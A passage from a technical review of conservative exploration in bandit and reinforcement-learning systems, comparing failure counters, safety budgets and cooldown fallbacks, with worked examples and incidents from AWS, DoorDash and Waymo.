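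*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of the constraint for such systems. It applies the constraint to expected rewards because no algorithm can guarantee it for the rewards actually received, since even the best policy could violate it through bad luck. The method also requires that any policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover systems where permanent damage, such as a crash, is possible.

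In this setting, the paper's upper bound on the number of baseline steps grows with the square root of the running time, whereas in a bandit problem it can stay fixed. In a simulated warehouse with room for six items, the conservative learner always met the constraint, while an ordinary learner often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to each episode, such as one walk by a robot from start to finish. The learner mixes the baseline policy with an exploratory one and shifts the mixture towards exploration as it learns. The safety requirement still only adds a separate term to the regret bound and doesn't multiply the regret from learning.

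### Learning during fallback rounds

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) studies learners that show a person two items, such as two answers from a language model, and see only which one the person prefers. The total score of the better items in each pair must be at least 1 − α times the total the baseline item would have scored.

In a fallback round, Deb and colleagues pair the baseline item with the promising item that the learner can learn most from. The pair is always safe because the constraint counts only the better item. Unlike the forced plays in a BALLAST cooldown, these rounds also provide data about the alternatives. Showing the baseline item twice would teach the learner nothing, because the person would be choosing at random between identical items.

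The paper proves that, with high probability, no fallback happens after a certain round, which also limits the total number of fallbacks. A fallback is possible only while the accumulated uncertainty about the learner's choices exceeds the safety credit. Every round, fallback or not, adds at least a fixed amount of credit, so the credit grows at least in proportion to time, while the uncertainty grows only a little faster than the square root of time.

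As a simplified example, suppose the credit after *t* rounds is 0.05*t* and the uncertainty is 2√*t*. They are equal at round 1,600, so all fallbacks come before then. Halving α also halves the credit per round, so fallbacks can occur until round 6,400.

In a simulation with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.05, an unprotected learner fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 99%. Its regret was 1.39 times the unprotected learner's, while always showing the baseline item gave 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In a second test, with a more general model of preferences and α = 0.02, the conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unprotected one. Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms beyond what their proofs cover, so the proofs don't guarantee the safety seen in these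 tests. They also haven't shown how much of the conservative learner's extra regret is unavoidable.

### Budget and counter on the same results

The same results can affect a budget and a counter very differently. In the server example, suppose we calculate the budget from actual results, as Du and colleagues do, and count each baseline request as 0.7. With α = 0.1, a success by the learner adds 0.37 to the budget and a failure subtracts 0.63. The learner starts with a budget of 7 from 100 baseline requests and may choose only while the budget is at least 0.63. The counter trips after three failures in a row.

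| Learner's results | Counter | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fails twice, succeeds once, and repeats | Never trips | Forces the baseline arm after 20 attempts |
| Fails every time from the start | Trips after 3 failures | Forces the baseline arm after 11 failures |
| Succeeds 100 times, then fails 3 times | Trips | Leaves the learner in control |
| Succeeds 90% of the time for 10,000 attempts, then fails every time | Trips after 3 failures of the outage | Forces the baseline arm after about 4,300 failures |

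On the first pattern, the budget eventually lets the learner make only about 19% of the choices, which keeps the overall success rate at 63%, compared with 33% under the counter.

The last row shows the main weakness of a budget. The learner has saved so much credit that it can fail thousands of times in a row without breaking the constraint. CUSUM avoids this because its score can't fall below zero, and an operator could similarly cap the saved credit. A cap of 6.3 would limit the learner to ten failures in a row. The constraint would still hold, because discarding credit only makes the learner more cautious, but the proofs that fallback eventually stops might no longer apply.

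An operator can also combine the budget with a failure counter. If the baseline arm always adds to the budget, the extra fallback rounds that the counter forces can't break the constraint. They only reduce how often the learner explores.

### The worst case for a counter

The theorems above cover budgets but not a counter with a cooldown. The simple derivation below gives the counter's worst case and is not a published result.

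Suppose that each result is a success or a failure, the wrapper trips after *F* failures in a row, and it then plays the fallback arm, with average reward μ₀, for *C* steps. The learner's steps fall into two kinds of block:

- Up to *F* − 1 failures followed by a success. The loss relative to the fallback arm is greatest with *F* − 1 failures, at μ₀ − 1/*F* per step.
- *F* failures followed by a cooldown. The expected loss is *F*μ₀ over *F* + *C* steps.

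The expected loss after *n* steps is therefore at most

$$n \cdot \max\left\{\mu_0-\frac{1}{F},\ \frac{F\mu_0}{F+C}\right\} + F\mu_0 ,$$

where the last term allows for an unfinished block. For μ₀ = 0.7, *F* = 3 and *C* = 20, the maximum is 0.367, which comes from the fail-fail-succeed pattern. Over 10,000 steps, the system could have about 3,670 fewer successes than the fallback arm alone, and a longer cooldown wouldn't help.

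A budget with α = 0.1 limits the loss to 700 over the same period. That limit also grows with time, but the operator chooses how fast. A counter can match it here only with *F* = 1 and a cooldown of at least nine steps, so that every failure leads to nine fallback rounds, as it does under a budget without saved credit.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of the proofs assume that each arm's average reward, or its dependence on the features, stays constant. Wu and colleagues also analyse the case where the baseline arm's reward is fixed but the other arms' rewards can change arbitrarily. The constraint can still hold, but the part of the bound due to the safety constraint becomes proportional to 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In the server example, that factor rises from 14 to about 204. Their paper left open whether so large an increase is necessary.

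A change in the baseline arm does more damage. If its success rate falls from 70% to 50% and the learner still counts each baseline request as 0.7, every fallback appears to add 0.07 to the budget but actually falls 0.13 short of the required 0.63. The system therefore gets further below its promised level the more it uses the fallback. A learner that estimates the baseline's success rate from its own data would correct this error only slowly if its record is long.

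The confidence intervals also require that extremely large random deviations be very rare. Success-or-failure results always meet this condition, but losses from outages may not, because one long outage can cause more loss than thousands of short ones. The intervals would then be too narrow, and the learner would explore when it shouldn't. Late results are easier to handle. The learner can count a missing result as zero until it arrives, though it will then use the fallback more often.

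*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) proves a different kind of limit on losses relative to a baseline. It warns designers to check the assumptions of a conservative wrapper before relying on the wrapper's guarantee.

Counters probably remain in use largely because they are easier to set up. A counter needs only a definition of failure and two numbers, while a budget needs a reward scale and a trustworthy value for the baseline arm under current conditions. Many operators also worry more about a run of failures that could crash the system than about its average performance over a month. A budget would be hard to apply to BALLAST, because the conservative timeout did well in one scenario and failed in every election in another, so no single value of μ₀ fits it.

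## Arguments for and against automatic fallback

The argument for letting a failure counter take control from a learner has five premises:

1. Learners sometimes fail many times in a row.
2. They correct themselves too slowly to prevent serious harm.
3. A simple trigger can detect repeated failure.
4. The fallback arm does better than the learner in that state.
5. People can easily check a simple rule.

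If any of the first four is false, the rule is useless or harmful. The last is a reason to prefer a failure counter over a more sophisticated safeguard.

### Do learners fail repeatedly?

The worst cases that Hè and colleagues found in three trained network controllers came largely from a few recurring mistakes. The controller that distributes work among servers kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. Pensieve chose video resolutions that the connection couldn't sustain when it slowed. These controllers had stopped learning, so they would repeat such mistakes for as long as the conditions lasted. The researchers searched for bad cases, so their results don't show how common such cases are.

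Exploration can also cause repeated failures. Barot and Borkhatariya (2026), in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, tested AdaptR4j, a LinUCB learner with 30 arms. Each arm is a complete group of settings for a web service's circuit breaker, retries and limit on simultaneous calls. Sixteen of the arms let more than half of all requests fail in at least one scenario, and the learner kept choosing them. It scored lower on its own reward function than fixed default settings did in three of the four scenarios where a good result was possible.

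That result depends on how much the worst minutes count. A minute in which the breaker rejected every call scored about −20. When Barot and Borkhatariya limited the penalty to −2 per minute, the same learner scored better than the default in all four scenarios. An operator who cares mainly about averages therefore has less reason to install a circuit breaker than one who worries about the worst minutes.

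### Do they correct themselves in time?

A bandit algorithm can have low average regret and still occasionally do extremely badly. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose average regret grows as slowly as theory allows, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. They proved that the probability of a regret *R* above a large amount *x* is roughly

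$$P(R > x) \approx \frac{1}{x} .$$

The ≈ sign means both sides shrink at about the same rate, not that they are equal. A loss ten times as large is therefore only about ten times as rare. If the formula held exactly, losses between 1,000 and 10,000 would contribute as much to the average as losses between 100 and 1,000.

Such losses are most likely when the best arm has bad luck in its first few trials. The learner then plays that arm so rarely that it takes a very long time to discover the mistake. The problem is worse if rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes, or if failures come in bursts. Average regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of steps.

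The 1/*x* formula holds for nearly all continuous rewards. Very large losses are somewhat rarer when each result is either a success or a failure. In the server example, where the two best waiting times succeed 80% and 70% of the time, Fan and Glynn's formula for a common version of UCB gives about 1/*x*^1.34, so a loss ten times as large is about 1/22 as likely. Doubling exploration changes 1/*x* to 1/*x*² or better, which makes a loss ten times as large at most 1/100 as likely, but it also roughly doubles average regret.

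These results show that learners can correct themselves very slowly, but a failure counter wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the learner settles on the long wait, which succeeds 70% of the time, and neglects the medium wait. Over a million requests, it would get 100,000 fewer successes than with the medium wait. A three-failure counter would trip about every 51 requests, but if the long wait is also the fallback arm, the system would keep using it.

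Critics can also reply that a learner built for changing conditions makes the rule redundant. *DARLING* (2026) explains that some of these learners discount or discard old results, some restart on a schedule, and some restart when a statistical test detects a change.

Discarding old results can help a learner switch away from a failing arm much sooner. Suppose the earlier arm, with 4,000 successes in 5,000 trials, starts failing every time while another arm still succeeds 70% of the time. A greedy learner that keeps every result needs 715 failures before it switches, but only about seven if it keeps just the last 50 trials of each arm. Using fewer trials makes its estimates less accurate even when nothing changes, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points for an arm that succeeds 80% of the time. In Wang's test, BALLAST recovered slightly faster without its wrapper, which is consistent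 with the idea that a good learner may not need one.

However, learners that detect changes don't always work as intended. MASTER, a prominent method, restarts when its results are worse than they should be under constant conditions. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that this test fails over a critical range of run lengths, so MASTER effectively restarts at random. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) reports an error in the published proof of MASTER's guarantee. The paper also proposes a separate change detector that engineers can add to an ordinary bandit algorithm.

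Even a timely restart doesn't fully replace a fallback, because a restarted learner has to try the bad arms again, possibly during an outage. The fallback gives the system a safe action to take until conditions are calm enough to try those arms again.

### Can a counter see the failure, and does the fallback help?

A counter can only detect failures that someone has defined. Sage, one of the three network controllers, sent data far too slowly on a fast link with occasional losses. A wrapper that counted lost packets might trip on such a link, but if its fallback were to send more slowly, the sending rate would still be too low.

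AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues against fallbacks more generally. Amazon's engineers almost never use them, because a fallback that runs only in emergencies is hard to test and its bugs can stay hidden for years. A fallback must also be worse than the normal method in some way, or the system would use it all the time. The article recommends making the normal method more reliable instead.

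This objection is weaker when the fallback is one of the learner's own arms, because the learner also plays that arm in normal conditions. It still applies in the rare case where every learner needs the fallback at once.

A fallback can also reduce harm without restoring useful work. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that stops a robot when it detects danger. When the researchers deliberately introduced a fault in the robot's controller, stopping at the alarm reduced unsafe runs from 46% to 11%. The robot completed its task in about 6% of runs, with or without the stop. The researchers had to correct the controller to restore useful work.

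### Can people check the rule?

A three-failure rule is much easier to trace by hand than an ensemble's disagreement score. But even simple settings can be wrong without anyone noticing. In AdaptR4j's first version, the engineers set the breaker's threshold to 0.50, but the Resilience4j library takes a percentage, so the breaker opened at a failure rate of 0.5% instead of 50%, which in practice meant at the first error.

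A simple rule can have complicated effects. BALLAST's cooldown takes one sentence to explain, but it can last forever if the safe arm keeps failing. Anyone reviewing the code also has to check how the rule behaves when the fallback fails and when many copies run together.

### When the rule pays

Even if all five premises hold, the rule has to prevent more harm than its false trips cause. Suppose a step costs 0 with a healthy learner, 1 with the fallback and 5 with a broken learner. Let π be the share of time in which the learner is broken, and *f* the share of healthy time that false trips give to the fallback. If detection is immediate, the rule saves 4 per step while the learner is broken and costs *f* per step while it is healthy. It breaks even when

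$$4\pi = f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{f}{4+f} .$$

With a 20-step cooldown, the formula gives a fallback share *f* of 1.8% for a learner that normally fails 10% of the time and 28% for one that normally fails 30%. The rule is then a net benefit if the first learner is broken more than about 0.45% of the time, or the second more than about 6.5%.

However, detection takes time. The following table assumes that it always takes 14 steps, the average wait for three failures in a row at a 50% failure rate.

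| Fault and cooldown | Break-even, 1.8% false fallback | Break-even, 28% false fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection | 0.45% | 6.5% |
| Fault lasts 100 steps, fallback runs until it ends | 0.52% | 7.5% |
| Very long fault, learner returns after every 20 fallback steps | 0.76% | 11% |
| Fault lasts 20 steps, fallback runs until it ends | 1.5% | 19% |
| Fault lasts 20 steps, fallback runs for 20 steps | 3.4% | 29% |
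| Fault lasts 14 steps or less | Never pays | Never pays |

The delay before the wrapper trips matters much more for short faults than for long ones. When a fault lasts 20 steps, the wrapper trips after 14. A 20-step cooldown then covers the last six steps of the fault and 14 steps in which the learner would have worked normally.

Whether automatic fallback is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a broken learner does. Suppose a learner breaks once a month for ten minutes, or about 0.02% of the time. If the rule forces the fallback unnecessarily 1.8% of the time and detects real failures immediately, it is worthwhile only if a step with the broken learner causes at least 79 times the loss of a step with the fallback. That is plausible if repeated failures can crash the system, but not if each failure only delays one user.

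The fault that breaks the learner may also raise the cost of the fallback. If the fallback costs 4.5 per step instead of 1 while the learner is broken, the break-even points with immediate detection rise to 3.5% and 36%. If it costs 5 or more, the rule never lowers the total cost.

### Turning a partial failure into a total one

Brooker objects that circuit breakers treat a service as either working or broken, although large systems usually fail in part. In Brooker's example, a database splits names alphabetically across three machines (A–H, I–R and S–Z). A convention for people called Aaron overloads the first machine, while the other two work normally. The breaker can either open, which also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy, or stay closed, which doesn't help.

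A wrapper around a learner has the same problem if it counts all requests together. If a third of requests go to the overloaded machine and all of them fail, three failures in a row occur about every 39 requests. Each time, the wrapper forces the fallback arm on every user.

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe incidents at DoorDash, a food-delivery company with over 500 services. In one, a bug that affected one type of order stopped customers from cancelling any order. In another, an automated program reading the website sent badly formed requests. One service reported them as invalid, but the service that called it turned this into a general server error. These errors opened an internal circuit breaker and caused an outage for other users.

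One remedy is to narrow each breaker's scope. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose breakers that keep separate counts based on the chain of services that led to a call, or on the call's contents, such as the type of order. In Brooker's example, a separate counter for each machine would trip after three failed requests for A–H names, or about nine requests overall, without affecting other users.

Narrow scopes make general faults slower to detect. If a fault affects everyone, one shared counter trips after three failures, while 1,000 separate counters need 3,000 failures before all have tripped. Engineers also have to choose the right divisions in advance. Brooker doubts that callers know enough about the inside of a service to do this, and Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open how to warn developers that a breaker's scope is too broad.

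Another remedy is to restrict only the extra load and let ordinary requests through. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker compares two ways to do this for retries. A circuit breaker can stop all retries when the failure rate passes a threshold. A token bucket allows a retry only if the caller has saved a token. If each success adds a tenth of a token, retries can't exceed about a tenth of successes for long, however many requests fail.

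Neither circuit breakers nor token buckets work well when many callers each send only a few requests. In Brooker's simulation, breakers stopped retries too early in this case because a small sample can contain many failures by chance. Token buckets stopped them too late because each caller started with a full bucket and took a long time to empty it.

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services in which three failed 60% of requests. Ordinary retries reduced the overall success rate from 55.4% without retries to 41.5%. With a retry budget that shrank as failures rose, the success rate was 54.9%, and a circuit breaker did about as well. Making no retries was slightly better than using the budget in all three scenarios, so the test shows that budgets limit the damage from retries, but not that retries help.

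A wrapper could limit duplicate requests in the same way. If each answered request added a tenth of a token and each duplicate used one, duplicates couldn't overload the servers even if the learner chose a very short wait. The wrapper would then not have to force one waiting time on every user.

### When every learner trips at once

A fallback that works for one learner may fail when all of them use it at once. Suppose 100 learners share a backup server that can handle 20, and each learner spends 1.8% of its time in fallback. If their breakers trip independently, an average of 1.8 learners need the server at any time. But if a single fault trips every breaker, the load is five times the server's capacity.

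Amazon had an outage of this kind around 2001. Its web servers kept copies of shipping times in local caches, and if a cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the requests overwhelmed the database, taking down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too. According to AWS, without the fallback customers would have lost only the display of shipping times.

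The scarce resource can also be the people who answer a system's requests for help. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

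Learners that trip at the same time and have the same 60-second cooldown will all start exploring again at the same moment. Adding a random amount to each cooldown spreads out their return, but engineers often leave out such variation. Mehan and Saluja found random variation in only one of 113 retry settings in production code from open-source Python projects.

A limit on simultaneous trips also helps, such as Envoy's cap on the number of servers it removes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how, in October 2025, an automatic system without an adequate limit removed healthy capacity from service. Health checks were alternating between success and failure because new machines didn't yet have working network connections. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and ended it at 9:36 by turning off automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity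 a load balancer can remove in response to failed health checks.

### One user's failures, another user's fallback

If several users share one cooldown record, failures caused by one can send the others to the fallback. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in gateways that pass requests from many customers to a shared group of language models. When a model fails for one customer, the gateway may stop using it for everyone. This is sensible if the model is down, but not if that customer has exceeded a limit or the model has already recovered. The fallback can also break a customer's rules, for example by sending data to another region.

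Gao and colleagues gave each customer a separate cooldown for rate-limit errors and kept a shared one for other faults. After the models had recovered, the original gateway still sent 54 of 60 requests from unaffected customers to the fallback, while the gateway with separate cooldowns sent none. But separate cooldowns also mean that each customer has to discover a shared shortage independently. With 64 customers, the median number of requests to the overloaded models rose from 15 to 209.

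### Hiding the fault

A working fallback can hide a broken learner. In the earlier example with a 100-step cooldown, a faulty learner failed 50% of the time and the fallback 20%. Because the learner chose only 12% of the actions, the combined failure rate was 24%, which an operator might mistake for a small, temporary rise in failures.

The measurements can also be misleading. Barot and Borkhatariya's first results for AdaptR4j showed an error rate of 0.1% and very fast responses, even though 94.5% of users' requests had failed in one scenario and 97.4% in another. The circuit breaker's threshold was set a hundred times too low, so it rejected almost every request. The software measured only calls that reached the service, so it didn't count the rejections as errors. The rejections also took almost no time, which improved the average speed. The learner therefore got its best rewards from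 the settings that rejected the most requests.

Barot and Borkhatariya found the mistake by comparing the learner's figures with those of the program that generated the test traffic. They now count every failure where the user sees it and read the settings back from the running software after each change. They also treat results that look too good as a bug until they can explain them.

### Caution can hurt people too

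Stopping or refusing to act may harm other people, although engineers often regard it as free of risk. A stopped taxi blocks the street, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped taxis could obstruct emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin becomes dangerously ill.

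The break-even calculation should include these harms. If each fallback step causes a loss of 1 to the operator and 5 to other people, fallback does more harm than the broken learner, and the rule shouldn't trip. The harm may also grow over time, as with the insulin pump, so a fallback that is safe for a minute may need a second plan for the next hour. During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was also cautious, but it cleared the streets instead of blocking them.

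### When each side is right

Automatic fallback makes sense where faults last much longer than they take to detect, false trips do little harm, and every learner can use the fallback at the same time. Switching off duplicate requests can meet these conditions if duplicates are causing an overload, because each server that switches them off reduces the load on the others.

The objections to automatic fallback are stronger when faults are brief, when they affect only some users and the wrapper can't tell which, or when the fallback needs a scarce resource such as a database or a human operator. In these cases, removing dangerous arms beforehand may be better. In AdaptR4j's tests, most of the benefit came from safeguards on the choice of arms. When the main concern is a long outage, Wang suggests constraints that explicitly limit the worst-case downtime, which a failure counter doesn't do.

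Operators can only find out which case they are in if they keep the right records. A useful log contains:

- the results that caused each trip, and which users or machines they came from;
- the start and end of each cooldown, and the settings in force at the time;
- separate failure rates for the learner and the fallback, measured where users see the result;
- the arm that the learner would have chosen at each step of the cooldown.

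Alerts should cover the fallback itself as well as failures. If false trips normally put a learner in fallback 1.8% of the time, a day when it spends 10% of its time there deserves attention, even if users have noticed nothing. Operators also need to know when many learners are in fallback at once, when a cooldown lasts unusually long, and when users report more failures than the wrapper has counted.

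AWS advises running any essential fallback in production as often as possible. A learner that makes 100 choices a second could use its fallback for 1% of them, which would test it about once a second. Such small tests wouldn't have revealed Amazon's database problem, which appeared only when all the caches failed together. Rehearsals should therefore also include the case in which every learner trips under full load, and the return to normal afterwards. Similarly, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that after driverless taxis handled a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.
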